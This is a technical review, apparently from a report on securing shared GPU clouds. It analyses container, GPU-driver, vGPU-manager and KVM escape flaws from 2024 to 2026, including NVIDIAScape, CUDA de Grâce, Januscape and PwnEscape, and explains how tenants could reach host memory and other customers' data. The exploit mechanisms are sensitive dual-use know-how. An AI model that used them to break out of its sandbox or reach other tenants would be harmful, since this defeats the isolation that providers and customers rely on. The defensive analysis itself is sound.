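Exposure may have depended on configuration as well as version. kidbomb reproduced the escape on version 1.17.7, but first selected a specific forward-compatibility method because the new hook would not otherwise run. NVIDIA's notes list a different method as the default for that version. Wiz does not mention that the escape may depend on this setting. Operators of older installations could not rely on the setting for protection, because it first appeared in 1.17.7.

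NVIDIA scored NVIDIAScape 9.0, while the Zero Day Initiative (2025), which runs Pwn2Own, scored it 8.8. The scores differ because NVIDIA classed the attack vector as "adjacent network" and the Zero Day Initiative classed it as "local". The distinction matters little for a provider that runs customers' images.

### CVE-2026-24260: another race, with few public details

On 1 July 2026, NVIDIA disclosed another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Its description, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), lists code execution, higher privileges and data tampering as possible results but does not identify the operation at fault. NVIDIA scored the flaw 8.5, assuming that the attacker starts with low privileges and that the attack is complex. It also assumed that the damage can spread beyond the toolkit, which would fit a container escape.

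However, no one appears to have demonstrated an escape publicly. Tenable (2026), which makes vulnerability scanners, listed no known exploit on 6 July. The evidence for a host takeover is therefore weaker than for CVE-2024-0132 or NVIDIAScape, where Wiz demonstrated one.

NVIDIA released the fix in version 1.19.1 in May, more than a month before it disclosed the flaw. NewReleases' *github NVIDIA/nvidia-container-toolkit v1.19.1* reproduces the list of changes, which doesn't mention a security fix, so an operator who relied on it would have had no reason to hurry. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offers no workaround that meets the company's standards, so operators have to update. NVIDIA appears to have published no further bulletin about the toolkit between July and early December 2026.

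### How many hosts were exposed?

When Wiz announced CVE-2024-0132, it estimated that the flaw affected more than 35% of cloud environments. Its later estimate for NVIDIAScape was 37%. SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* explains that this figure came from an analysis of more than 100,000 public cloud environments, about 37% of which "could be vulnerable". The Hacker News reported simply that the flaw affected 37% of environments.

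The estimates count environments rather than servers or GPUs. An environment is presumably one organisation's cloud accounts, so a company with one vulnerable machine may count the same as a provider with thousands. Wiz points out that many machine images for AI work come with the toolkit preinstalled. An engineer who starts a virtual machine from one of these images could add an environment to the total without running a stranger's container.

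An attacker also needs a way to run an image on the machine. Wiz distinguishes between single-user machines and shared clusters. On a single-user machine, the attacker has to trick someone into downloading a malicious image or tamper with an image the victim already uses, and then takes over that user's machine. On a shared cluster, an attacker with permission to start containers may reach other tenants' data on the same node, along with credentials that give access to the rest of the service. Wiz considers AI services that accept customers' images to be at particular risk. It matters little whether the machine is reachable from the internet, because the attack arrives inside the image.

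Ashur and Hassan (2025) argue in *Understanding the NVIDIAScape (CVE‑2025‑23266) Container Toolkit Vulnerability* that most AI workloads were probably safe. They work for Upwind, another cloud security company, and both companies sell tools for finding vulnerable machines. Their strongest point is that NVIDIAScape does not let an attacker out of a virtual machine, and many managed Kubernetes services run each node in one.

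That boundary does not protect other containers on the same node. An attacker therefore gains little when each customer has a separate virtual machine, but can reach other customers whose containers run in the same one. Wiz's percentages do not separate these cases, so they cannot show how many tenants were at risk from their neighbours. Wiz also found vulnerable providers with shared clusters, which is better evidence that the danger was real but does not show how common such clusters were.

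There is little public evidence that criminals have exploited the toolkit's flaws. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) includes a CISA assessment, made the day after details of NVIDIAScape appeared, that recorded no exploitation. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* reports that the South Korean provider NHN Cloud disclosed a breach in December 2026 and blamed an unnamed flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver, which is separate from the toolkit.

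### Does the Container Device Interface avoid these flaws?

The Container Device Interface (CDI) is a standard for describing what a container needs to use a device. A specification on the host lists the device files, libraries and hooks, and the container software adds them to the container. The older method, which NVIDIA calls legacy mode, relies more on the toolkit's own code to find and mount files while the container starts. NVIDIA made CDI the default for its runtime in version 1.18.0 and deprecated legacy mode, which operators can still use.

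| Flaw | CVSS score from NVIDIA | Affected toolkit versions | Affected GPU Operator versions | Fixed toolkit version | Does CDI avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 9.0 | Up to 1.16.1 | Up to 24.6.1 | 1.16.2, incompletely | Yes |
| CVE-2025-23359 | 8.3 | Up to 1.17.3 | Up to 24.9.1 | 1.17.4 | Yes |
| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7; before 1.17.5, only in CDI mode | Up to 25.3.0; before 25.3.0, only in CDI mode | 1.17.8 | No |
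| CVE-2026-24260 | 8.5 | Up to 1.19.0 | Up to 26.3.1 | 1.19.1 | NVIDIA lists no exemption |

CDI avoided the first two flaws because it bypassed the code that mounted libraries from the image. It did not avoid NVIDIAScape, which affected only systems in CDI mode before version 1.17.5, probably because CDI already used other hooks with the same defect. kidbomb shows that a second hook, which updates the container's index of libraries, also lacked its own environment before the fix.

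CVE-2026-24260 affects releases in which CDI was the default, and NVIDIA did not exempt CDI in its description, though it did for the first two flaws. CDI may still be unaffected, because the error could be in the legacy code that those releases still contain. Without more detail from NVIDIA, an operator cannot safely treat CDI as a substitute for the update. CDI also depends on the software that applies its specifications, and one of the 2026 containerd flaws worked through CDI.

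### A design problem or ordinary defects?

The four flaws are part of a longer list. A November 2025 update from SUSE, a Linux distributor, names nine toolkit flaws with CVE numbers from 2024 and 2025, and GCVE reproduces it. Several involve links or weak isolation. The flaws vary in severity. Wiz's *CVE-2024-0134* describes one that scored 4.1 and let a crafted image create unauthorised files on the host.

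Scrutiny probably explains part of this total. Wiz was studying whether customers who share a GPU could read each other's data, but set that work aside after noticing how many opportunities for an escape the toolkit offered. Other researchers then examined NVIDIA's patches, as often happens after a serious disclosure. NVIDIA is not unusual in finding this work difficult, since runc, which is older, has had its own series of race conditions. NVIDIAScape came from a simple omission that NVIDIA could correct without redesigning the toolkit.

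The case for a design problem rests more on where the flaws occurred and what they allowed. Forward compatibility was involved in CVE-2024-0132, in the bypass of its fix, and in another flaw after NVIDIA rebuilt the feature as a hook. Each time, privileged code used something from the image that the tenant could control. Because of this design, an ordinary mistake with a link or an environment variable, which might cause little harm in a program without special privileges, can give a tenant root on the host.

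NVIDIA has made changes that could limit the damage from mistakes it has not yet found. Version 1.17.7 runs the hook that updates the library index in isolated namespaces. Version 1.18.1 adopted os.Root, according to the change list on NewReleases. This feature of the Go programming language is meant to keep file operations inside a chosen directory, even if links point elsewhere. Both changes may have prevented other flaws, but they did not end the race conditions, since the later CVE-2026-24260 still affected version 1.19.0.

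The toolkit cannot avoid this risk completely while it prepares tenants' images on a machine they share. Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier besides the container, such as a virtual machine. If each tenant has a separate virtual machine with its own copy of the toolkit, an attacker needs a second flaw to reach another tenant, for example in the hypervisor or the software that lets tenants share the GPU.

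## Can a flaw in the GPU driver or virtual GPU software open the host?

The Container Toolkit finishes most of its work before a tenant's program starts. After that, the program depends on NVIDIA's GPU driver, which is part of the host's kernel if there is no virtual machine in between. *CUDA de Grâce* (Palmiotti and Lovejoy, 2025), by two IBM researchers, demonstrated a container escape through the driver on a live cloud service.

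An attacker might also escape a virtual machine through the vGPU manager, which runs on the host and serves every virtual machine that shares a GPU. NVIDIA has disclosed a series of flaws in the manager, but the public evidence that anyone has escaped through it is much weaker.

### Why container restrictions do not keep a tenant away from the driver

A program needs the driver to reserve GPU memory or queue work for the GPU. It opens the device files that the toolkit placed in the container and sends commands to the driver through the ioctl system call. The security company Quarkslab points out that ordinary users can open most of the driver's device files. NVIDIA intends only its own libraries to send these commands, but any program in the container can send them directly.

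An operator can narrow this access but cannot remove it. Running the container as a non-root user doesn't help much, because the driver accepts commands from ordinary users. AppArmor can stop a program from opening a device file, but the model needs that file. A seccomp filter can block particular ioctl commands, but it can't check the data that many of them point to, which is the same limit Docker met with socketcall. Even gVisor has to forward GPU commands to the driver on the host. It can reject commands it does not recognise, but a flaw in a permitted command can still affect the host's kernel.

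Corrupting the driver is serious because nothing isolates it from the rest of the kernel. Kernel memory holds each process's user identity, capabilities and namespaces. An attacker who can change these can remove a process's confinement and give it root privileges.

The driver also contains a lot of code that could have flaws. A talk abstract from SoCal Linux Expo (2026) claims that GPU drivers rival the Linux kernel in complexity but get a fraction of the scrutiny. The company behind the talk sells GPU security, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but NVIDIA's recent disclosures give the claim some support. In May 2026, NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws in its GPU drivers and related software, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. On 30 September, it disclosed 114, including 98 in the driver. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026)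 reports that 63 of those 98 were high severity and 35 were medium.

The jump doesn't necessarily mean the driver is getting worse. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) counted disclosed flaws in the software that AI clouds use. They found no clear rise across a group of programs that included NVIDIA's driver, but they found a rise in NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software as a whole. They thought heavier use and faster changes explained that rise better than the use of AI tools to find flaws. However, they published a month before NVIDIA's September disclosure.

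### How a crash in the driver became access to kernel memory

Quarkslab found two flaws that show how a small mistake in the driver can expose the whole kernel. NVIDIA fixed both in October 2025.

CVE-2025-23300 involves memory that the driver manages but that belongs to no particular GPU. One function treated every block of memory as belonging to a GPU, so it followed a null pointer when a block did not. On its own, this bug crashes the process that made the request.

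CVE-2025-23280 made the crash more dangerous. While the driver handles a request, it adds a temporary record to an index that all requests share. The driver kept that record on the process's kernel stack, scratch memory that the kernel frees when the process dies. If the process crashed partway through, the driver never removed the record, and the index then pointed to freed memory. This is called a use-after-free. An attacker who can write new data into the freed memory can supply false data to any code that still relies on it.

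Together, the flaws let Quarkslab read and write kernel memory from a program with no special privileges. Quarkslab tested them on a laptop, using a version of the driver packaged for servers, and did not attempt a container escape. The method relied on the laptop's webcam interface to control the freed memory. A cloud server is unlikely to have a webcam, so a cloud tenant might have needed a different way to exploit the same flaws.

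NVIDIA fixed the flaws by making the driver skip the faulty step for memory that has no GPU. It also moved the temporary record to safer memory, but apparently only in the function where Quarkslab had triggered the crash. Other functions still keep their records on the stack. Quarkslab suggests another crash could expose them in the same way, though it has not tested this.

Driver flaws can also extend attacks that start in the hardware. An attack called GPUBreach combines Rowhammer on the GPU's memory with weaknesses in the driver, and can give an attacker administrator access to the whole machine, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*.

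### CUDA de Grâce: an escape on Azure

Palmiotti and Lovejoy presented their work in October 2025 at Hexacon, a security conference in Paris. They belong to IBM's X-Force Offensive Research group, which attacks systems to find flaws. They targeted a serverless GPU service on Microsoft's Azure. Customers of such a service supply a container, and the provider chooses a machine to run it on.

The flaw was a race condition that could make the driver free the same memory twice. The kernel may then allocate that memory to two parts of the system at once, which lets an attacker who controls one part change data that belongs to the other. Palmiotti and Lovejoy turned this into a reliable attack, escaped from their container and took control of the host.

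They described attacks on other tenants as a possible next step, but there is no public report that they read another customer's data. It is also unclear whether the host they controlled was a physical server or one of Azure's virtual machines. If it was a physical server, they could have reached every tenant on it, but if it was a virtual machine that Azure had reserved for one customer, they would have needed another flaw to reach anyone else.

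NVIDIA published the flaw as CVE-2025-23282 and gave it a CVSS score of 7.0, lower than the scores of the toolkit flaws that Wiz exploited. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23282* (2025) helps explain the lower score. NVIDIA assumed that the attack was complex and that the damage would stay within the security boundary around the driver. The second assumption makes sense on a workstation, where the kernel is already responsible for everything an attacker could reach. On a host that runs several customers' containers, the same damage crosses the only barrier between them.

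Tenable also lists the flaw's EPSS score, which was about 0.01%. EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, but it predicts activity across the whole internet and cannot account for how one provider arranges its servers. A low score is therefore little reassurance to an operator whose design matches the one that Palmiotti and Lovejoy attacked.

heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* lists fixed versions of the Linux driver in three branches: 535.274.02, 570.195.03 and 580.95.05. NVIDIA has since credited Palmiotti and Lovejoy with finding another flaw, CVE-2025-33219, but the credit does not indicate that they used it for an escape.

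### What the same driver flaw gives an attacker in different places

When containers run directly on the host, an attacker who exploits the driver may be able to read the weights and keys of every workload on the machine, even if each container has its own MIG instance. Only the provider can install a fix for the driver, because tenants do not control the host's kernel.

With pass-through, the same flaw exposes only the guest and any containers in it. This matters to an AI company that runs its own users' code in the guest, but a customer who rented the virtual machine to attack others on the same host gains almost nothing. The guest's administrator has to update its driver, and the provider may be unable to.

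Fly.io, a cloud company that rented GPUs to the public, chose pass-through over MIG and vGPU. conference-intel's *Shared-GPU Security Learnings from Fly.io* describes the remaining risks. A guest with direct control of a GPU might use it to send requests to other devices in the server, or to other GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between GPUs. The guest might also alter the GPU's firmware, the software stored on the device, so that the change is still there when the next customer uses it. Fly.io had to configure the IOMMU and the server's internal connections to limit these risks. An attacker who has corrupted the guest's driver would face the same barriers as one who rented the guest.

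How much an attacker gains from an escape depends on the service. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Wiz's Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) compared the results of exploiting one Container Toolkit flaw on several services. The escape gave no access to other tenants on Azure Container Instances, but on DigitalOcean's Paperspace it led to every tenant's models, secrets and source code. An attacker who escaped through the driver would probably find similar differences, because both routes lead to the host.

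### How a guest can attack the vGPU manager

Under vGPU, a guest cannot configure the physical GPU freely, since that would affect the other guests. Its driver therefore sends some requests to the vGPU manager, which has to check them and carry them out. A hostile tenant with root in the guest can replace the normal driver and send malformed requests. If the manager accepts a false length or uses memory after freeing it, the tenant may be able to corrupt the manager's memory.

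Because the manager serves every guest on the GPU, an attacker who controlled it might reach weights in another guest's share of GPU memory without breaking into that guest's operating system. The attacker might also use the manager's privileges to take over the host. Guests cannot fix the manager themselves because it belongs to the provider.

The table compares four flaws in the manager with CVE-2026-24187, the most severe flaw in the May 2026 update.

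| Flaw | Disclosed | Location | Error | Most serious outcome listed | Attacker described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23284 | August 2025 | vGPU manager | Writes past the end of a buffer on the stack | Code execution | Malicious guest |
| CVE-2025-33220 | January 2026 | vGPU manager | Uses memory after freeing it | Code execution | Malicious guest |
| CVE-2026-24200 | May 2026 | vGPU manager | Uses stack memory after freeing it | Code execution | Local user |
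| CVE-2026-24201 | May 2026 | vGPU manager | Accesses memory outside the permitted area | Data tampering or disclosure | Unspecified |
| CVE-2026-24187 | May 2026 | GPU driver | Uses memory after freeing it | Code execution | Unspecified |

NVIDIA says a malicious guest could trigger the flaws from August 2025 and January 2026. The descriptions from May are vaguer. Cybersecurity Help's *Use-after-free in NVIDIA Windows GPU Display Driver* attributes CVE-2026-24200 to a "local user", which could mean someone in a guest or someone who already has an account on the host. The first reading is more worrying. It is also likely, because the manager exists to process guests' requests. Cybersecurity Help lists no public exploit.

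CVE-2026-24201 appears less severe. NVIDIA's description, reproduced by GCVE (2026), lists data tampering, denial of service and information disclosure, but not code execution. The disclosure could still matter to a model owner if the information came from another guest, but NVIDIA doesn't specify what an attacker could read. The flaw affects several branches of the software, including versions up to vGPU 20.0 in the newest branch.

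CVE-2026-24187 has a CVSS score of 8.8. CVE-2026-24200 has a score of 7.0, according to a notice from the Abu Dhabi financial centre ADGM. When ranking the two flaws, a provider should consider how it assigns GPUs to tenants as well as the scores. If it gives each tenant a whole GPU by pass-through, CVE-2026-24187 threatens only the guest that contains the driver. If it uses vGPU, CVE-2026-24200 may be the greater risk, because a successful attack could compromise software that serves several customers.

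The driver flaw is a greater concern where many users run jobs directly on the same machine. OSG (2026), which coordinates computing shared between research institutions, reviewed NVIDIA updates covering the Linux driver and two programs for serving AI models, and considered the driver flaws the most relevant to its members.

Some driver flaws also affect the vGPU manager. Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (May 2026)* (2026) lists CVE-2026-24187 among the manager's flaws, and CIRCL's *CVE-2025-23282 (GCVE-0-2025-23282)* (2025) lists the manager as affected by the flaw from CUDA de Grâce. NVIDIA supplies a kernel driver for the host along with the manager, so one mistake can appear in both products. A guest may still be unable to trigger it, because the guest's ordinary commands go to its own driver and only some requests reach the host.

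### What "might lead to" means

NVIDIA usually writes that a successful exploit "might lead to" a list of outcomes. These are outcomes that the type of error could allow. The wording doesn't mean that anyone has achieved them or that the attack works on a normal server. Modern systems also have defences that can turn an attempt to run code into a crash.

A flaw described with this phrase may still be dangerous. NVIDIA described CVE-2025-23282 in the same cautious wording, and Palmiotti and Lovejoy used that flaw to take over a host. A provider cannot tell from the description alone which flaws a skilled attacker could turn into an escape.

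The listed outcomes can still help distinguish the flaws. In August 2025, NVIDIA also disclosed CVE-2025-23285, which let a guest access vGPU manager resources that it should not have been able to reach. The GCVE (2025) entry lists only denial of service as an outcome. A guest might therefore disrupt its neighbours, but NVIDIA gave no indication that it could read their data or run code on the host.

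No one appears to have published a working escape that uses any of the four manager flaws in the table. The flaws are good evidence that the manager handles hostile input unsafely in places, but weaker evidence that a tenant could have used them to reach the host.

### The critical vGPU flaw of September 2026

NVIDIA's September disclosure included 16 flaws in vGPU software. The most serious, CVE-2026-47574, is in the vGPU manager for Linux and has a CVSS score of 9.9, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026).

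If NVIDIA scored this flaw using version 3.1 of CVSS, as it did for CVE-2025-23282, a 9.9 means that the flaw's effects spread beyond the component that contains it. That would fit a guest gaining access to the host or to other guests. The score would also mean that NVIDIA classed the attack vector as "network", whereas it classed CVE-2025-23282 as "local". But the score measures potential harm, and no one has publicly demonstrated an escape through this flaw.

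The update also covers the older Maxwell, Pascal and Volta GPUs, which NVIDIA no longer supports regularly, according to WinFuture's *Nvidia stellt wichtigen Sicherheits-Patch für ältere GeForce-GPUs bereit* (2026). The affected models include NVIDIA's Tesla cards for data centres, although the news coverage concentrated on home users' graphics cards. A provider that rents out older GPUs cheaply may therefore need to patch hardware it no longer expects to update.

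### A break-in that a provider blamed on GPU drivers

The strongest sign that criminals have crossed this boundary is an attack on the South Korean provider NHN Cloud, which confirmed on 6 December 2026 that intruders had entered its cloud service and installed malicious code. According to the Chinese outlet 钛媒体's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞*, NHN Cloud said the intruders had used flaws in some NVIDIA GPU drivers to break into a hypervisor. The first attempt came on 29 November and targeted a data centre in Gwangju that is important to the company's AI services.

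NHN Cloud found signs that some customers' virtual servers had communicated with outside systems. This suggests the intruders affected tenants as well as the provider's own software. The company had not confirmed any leak of personal information, and it has not reported a theft of model weights.

The account leaves it unclear how the intruders got in. A flaw in a driver that runs only inside a guest would not normally give access to the hypervisor. The intruders may have attacked a driver on the host or the vGPU manager, or combined a driver flaw with another weakness. NHN Cloud did not name a CVE, so other providers can't tell whether the September updates would have stopped the attack. The company's statement is good evidence that an intrusion happened, but the only evidence for its technical cause is the company's own early assessment.

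### AMD, Google and Amazon chips

Other AI chips also need drivers, but far less public evidence exists about how those drivers fail on shared servers. AMD's GPU driver runs in the Linux kernel, so a container on the host can expose it much as it can expose NVIDIA's. The rise in disclosed flaws that Nanos and colleagues found also covers AMD's AI software, but they did not show that any of those flaws allowed an escape.

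Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are harder for outsiders to study because researchers mostly have to rent them from those companies. Customers usually get them with a virtual machine and run the driver inside it, so a driver flaw would first give an attacker control of the guest. No one appears to have published an escape to the host through either chip's driver, or through AMD's GPU driver on a cloud service. This may be because the isolation is better or because few people have looked.

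## How does a guest break out of a virtual machine?

An attacker who controls a guest needs a flaw in the hypervisor, or in the host software that works alongside it, to reach the host. Published flaws of this kind used to be rare. Wilhelm (2021), then at Google's Project Zero, described an escape through KVM. To his knowledge, it was the first public account of a KVM escape that did not rely on the separate program that imitates devices for the guest.

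In 2026, researchers disclosed at least six flaws in Linux that could let a guest reach its host. They affect a large part of the industry because, as Wilhelm pointed out, almost every large cloud except Microsoft's Azure runs on KVM.

### How page tables confine a guest

Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into real memory addresses. It does this with page tables, which the kernel maintains. Each entry in a table usually covers a page of 4 kilobytes.

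In a virtual machine, the processor translates each address twice. The guest kernel's page tables translate it to an address that looks like physical memory from inside the guest, and a second table, kept by KVM, translates that to an address in the host's real memory. The guest can rewrite its own tables but has no access to KVM's. If KVM's table has no entry for an address, the processor stops the guest and hands control to KVM. A guest cannot read its neighbour's memory because none of the addresses available to it lead there.

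This works only while KVM keeps the table accurate. The host's kernel constantly frees pages and reuses them for other purposes. If KVM frees a page that the guest can still reach, the guest can read or change whatever the kernel puts there next. The processor does not prevent this, because it just follows the table. It also caches recent translations to save time, so KVM has to clear the old ones from the cache whenever it removes an entry.

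### What else a guest can reach

On many hosts, a program called QEMU imitates the guest's disks and network cards, and a bug in QEMU can let a guest take over the program. VENOM, a well-known flaw from 2015, was in QEMU's imitation of a floppy disk controller. DigitalOcean told customers in *Update on CVE-2015-3456, aka the VENOM Security Vulnerability* (2015) that its servers used the affected software.

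Firecracker's short list of devices reduces this risk, but its guests still depend on KVM and the rest of the host's kernel. KVM imitates some hardware, including the interrupt controller, which tells a processor that a device needs attention. In June 2026, Hyunwoo Kim published ITScape (CVE-2026-46316), a race condition in KVM's imitation of the interrupt controller on ARM64, the 64-bit version of the Arm processor design. *Januscape* (Paganini, 2026) calls ITScape the first publicly demonstrated KVM escape on ARM64.

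The guest's network packets also pass through the host's ordinary networking code. Zhang (2026), in *Linux kernel*, reported that a guest could crash its host by sending malformed packets through a tap device, a virtual network connection that many hosts use. Linux developers had already fixed a related flaw, but their fix missed another path through the code. Yibelo, in *PwnEscape*, writes that a guest can also influence the host's packet filters and memory allocators, and argues that a sandbox's security depends on all of this software as well as on its hypervisor.

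Five more disclosures followed ITScape between July and November. Four of the flaws require nested virtualization. In the table, "x86" means the processor design that Intel and AMD share.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs in the guest | Processors | Shown on a live cloud service | Shown elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Januscape, CVE-2026-53359 (July) | Root and nested virtualization | Intel and AMD | None | A host crash; Kim also reports running code on the host |
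| Zapscape, CVE-2026-64561 (August) | Root and nested virtualization | AMD, and Intel under an extra condition | None | Commands run on the host as root |
| CVE-2026-89775 (September) | Nested virtualization and control over how the guest arranges its memory | ARM64 | None | No public exploit |
| PwnEscape, CVE-2026-99999 (October) | Control of the packets that the guest sends | x86 | Reading about 32 bytes of host memory per packet at Vercel | A host crash and root on the host |
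| CVE-2026-99312 (November) | Root and nested virtualization | AMD | Reading about 127 GB of a DigitalOcean host's memory | Writing 32 bytes to a host kernel's memory |

Needing root access in the guest is not much of an obstacle, since a customer who rents a virtual machine normally gets it. Whether nested virtualization is available depends on the provider.

### Why nested virtualization causes so many flaws

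With nested virtualization, the host has an outer guest, which the customer controls, and an inner guest, which the outer guest runs.

The inner guest's addresses must be translated three times, by its own page tables, the outer guest's hypervisor and the host's KVM. Processors can do only two of these translations at once, so on Intel and AMD machines, KVM combines the outer guest's table with its own. It stores the result in a "shadow" table, which the processor uses while the inner guest runs.

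KVM originally needed shadow tables because early processors could not do even two translations. Most guests no longer use this code, but nested virtualization still does. Nesting also makes shadowing harder, because KVM has to keep the shadow table consistent with a table that belongs to the outer guest. A hostile customer can change that table at any time and arrange it in ways that no normal hypervisor would.

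KVM must also switch correctly between the outer and inner guests, each of which has its own processor settings, and check the settings that the outer guest supplies for the inner one. Rapid7 describes a 2021 flaw, CVE-2021-3656, in which KVM did not properly check one of these settings on AMD machines, which let an inner guest read and write the host's physical memory.

### Januscape: reusing the wrong page

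KVM keeps a record of each page in its shadow tables. When it needs a new page, it first looks for an existing one to reuse. KVM compared the pages' memory addresses but not their types (The Hacker News, 2026). Two pages can have the same address but do different jobs, so KVM sometimes reused the wrong one, and its records then no longer matched the tables.

The kernel usually detects the mismatch and shuts down to prevent further damage, which stops every virtual machine on the host. Sometimes, though, the kernel has already freed the page and given it to another part of the system, so KVM's cleanup code writes to memory it no longer owns. An attacker can influence where this write goes but not what it contains. Kim says he used this limited control to run code on the host as root.

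Kim's public demonstration only crashes the host, which takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. He withheld the version that takes control. The best evidence that this version works comes from kvmCTF, a programme Google started in 2024 to reward researchers who attack KVM in a controlled environment. Google offers up to $250,000 for a full escape, and Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reported that Google paid this amount for Januscape. Google probably wouldn't have paid the top reward for a crash alone, so the full exploit probably worked on its test system. That doesn't show that it would work on a commercial cloud. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* said in July that there were no known real attacks.

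The flaw was about 16 years old. The one-line fix makes KVM check a page's type as well as its address before reusing it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* gives the flaw a CVSS score of 7.8, and the public CVE record gives it 8.8. The scores differ only because Red Hat considers the attack harder to carry out.

The mistake was in KVM, so replacing QEMU with a safer program would not have helped. According to Paganini, Kim warned that Januscape could therefore threaten large clouds that have written their own virtualization software. Firecracker's use of Rust would not prevent this kind of flaw either.

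### Zapscape: checking a table before discarding part of it

KVM limits the number of shadow pages it keeps and discards some when it runs short. VirtFusion's *Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561)* explains how this caused the next flaw. Before adding a translation, KVM checked that the top page of the shadow table was still valid, then discarded other pages to make room.

This order was unsafe because a guest could make one page both the top of one table and a lower part of another. When KVM discarded the second table's contents to make room, it could also free the page it had just checked, then keep adding translations beneath it. The fix makes KVM check the top page after making room and start again if the page is no longer valid.

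Zapscape has a CVSS score of 7.0, lower than Januscape's, but the public evidence for a full escape is stronger. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Kim's demonstration can run commands on the host as root, and VirtFusion describes that exploit as public. On Intel hosts, but not AMD hosts, the attack works only if the provider makes two page-table depths available to the guest.

Linux developers had fixed another flaw in the shadow-table code, CVE-2026-46113, in May. Three flaws of the same type within three months suggest that this old code may contain more. They were also found partly because researchers were looking there. kvmCTF offered a large reward for KVM escapes, and Yibelo's team had also studied the shadow tables for kvmCTF.

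### CVE-2026-89775: an old translation on Arm

The September flaw involves the processor's cache of address translations. When KVM removes a page from a guest, it calculates how much of the cache to clear. The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access to Host Memory* (2026) explains that a guest could arrange its memory so that this calculation gave zero. KVM then cleared nothing, and the guest could keep reading and writing a page that the host had freed.

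Kim, who also found this flaw, says an attacker could use it to run code on the host. He has not published an exploit, so there is less evidence of an escape than with Zapscape. But the access he describes is more direct than in Januscape, since the guest can both read the page and choose what to write there.

Few hosts are likely to be exposed. Nested virtualization on ARM64 is experimental, needs recent hardware and is off unless the operator turns it on when the machine starts. The flaw also affects only recent versions of Linux. The public record lists 6.16 as the first, but the maintainer who tested the fix said the faulty behaviour began with 6.17. Versions 6.18.51 and 7.2.5 contain the fix.

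Operators of Arm-based AI systems such as the GH200 should check whether nested virtualization is on, but they have no reason to assume it is.

### CVE-2026-99312: 127 GB of a live host's memory

The November flaw gave researchers access to far more memory. For each of a guest's virtual processors, KVM keeps a pointer to the table that confines the guest. KVM switches this pointer to a different table while an inner guest runs. Oren Yomtov of Terra Security found that KVM did not always switch it back afterwards.

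When a reset signal called INIT stopped the inner guest, KVM returned to the outer guest but left the pointer aimed at a page it had freed. If the kernel then reused that page for the outer guest's own data, the processor treated the data as its table. The outer guest could fill the page with false entries that pointed anywhere in the host's memory. The fix makes KVM reset this part of its state after every INIT.

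Yomtov's team tested the flaw from a virtual machine rented from DigitalOcean. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory on AMD* (2026) reports that the team first read the host kernel's version text and then gained read-only access to about 127 GB of the host's memory. DigitalOcean confirmed that the attack worked on its hosts. The team tested writing to memory only on its own bare-metal server, where it changed 32 bytes of the running kernel's memory and confirmed the change with a separate program.

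The DigitalOcean test is the strongest evidence from 2026 that a guest could have read other customers' data on a commercial cloud. At two bytes per weight, 127 GB can hold a model with more than 60 billion weights. But a running model's weights are mostly in GPU memory, which the test did not cover, so an attacker would be more likely to find prompts, keys and access tokens. Nothing indicates that the researchers looked through other customers' data.

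Red Hat gave the flaw a preliminary score of 5.6 and listed denial of service as its only effect. The Linux kernel's security team scored it 8.8. The higher score fits the evidence better, because the DigitalOcean test showed that a guest could read the host's memory.

An earlier security fix created the flaw. According to Launchpad's *CVE 2022-3344*, an outer guest could originally crash the host by mishandling the shutdown of an inner guest. A 2022 patch corrected this, but it changed how KVM returned to the outer guest and overlooked the pointer. The mistake remained for almost four years.

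### PwnEscape: an escape through the host's network

Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found the bug behind PwnEscape in the networking code of the host's kernel, not in KVM. PwnEscape does not need nested virtualization.

Networks detect damaged packets using checksums, which are numbers calculated from each packet's contents. To save time, Linux can leave the checksum blank and fill it in later. The packet then carries instructions that specify where the calculation starts and where to write the result. A guest can supply these instructions with the packets it sends to the host.

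Yibelo found that the host did not check the instructions strictly enough. A packet arrives with an outer header for the local network, followed by an IP header with information such as the packet's length and destination. A checksum position that looked acceptable in the whole packet could fall inside the IP header once the kernel had moved past the outer one. When the kernel filled in the checksum, it overwrote part of an IP header it had already checked, and other networking code then relied on the altered header. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit had a similar flaw because it checked a path and used it later, but in PwnEscape the kernel itself makes the dangerous change.

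On Vercel's live service, each packet that the guest sent could carry back about 32 bytes of the host's memory, and the guest could repeat this indefinitely. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Vercel confirmed the leak. Copying one gigabyte this way would take more than 33 million packets, even if every packet returned something new, so it would be a slow way to steal a large model. A 256-bit encryption key is much smaller, at 32 bytes, but an attacker would still have to recognise it among the other data.

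Yibelo went further on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. Two packets crashed a host and every sandbox on it. He also gained root on a host, but stressed that he had not done this on any provider's live systems.

PwnEscape has a CVSS score of 9.3, the highest of the five flaws. Cimpanu (2026), in *PwnEscape vulnerability lets you escape KVM*, considers it more dangerous than earlier KVM escapes because it is easier to exploit and does not depend on an unusual configuration. That is a good reason to expect it to affect more hosts. But the DigitalOcean test gave researchers access to much more data on a live service than the Vercel test did.

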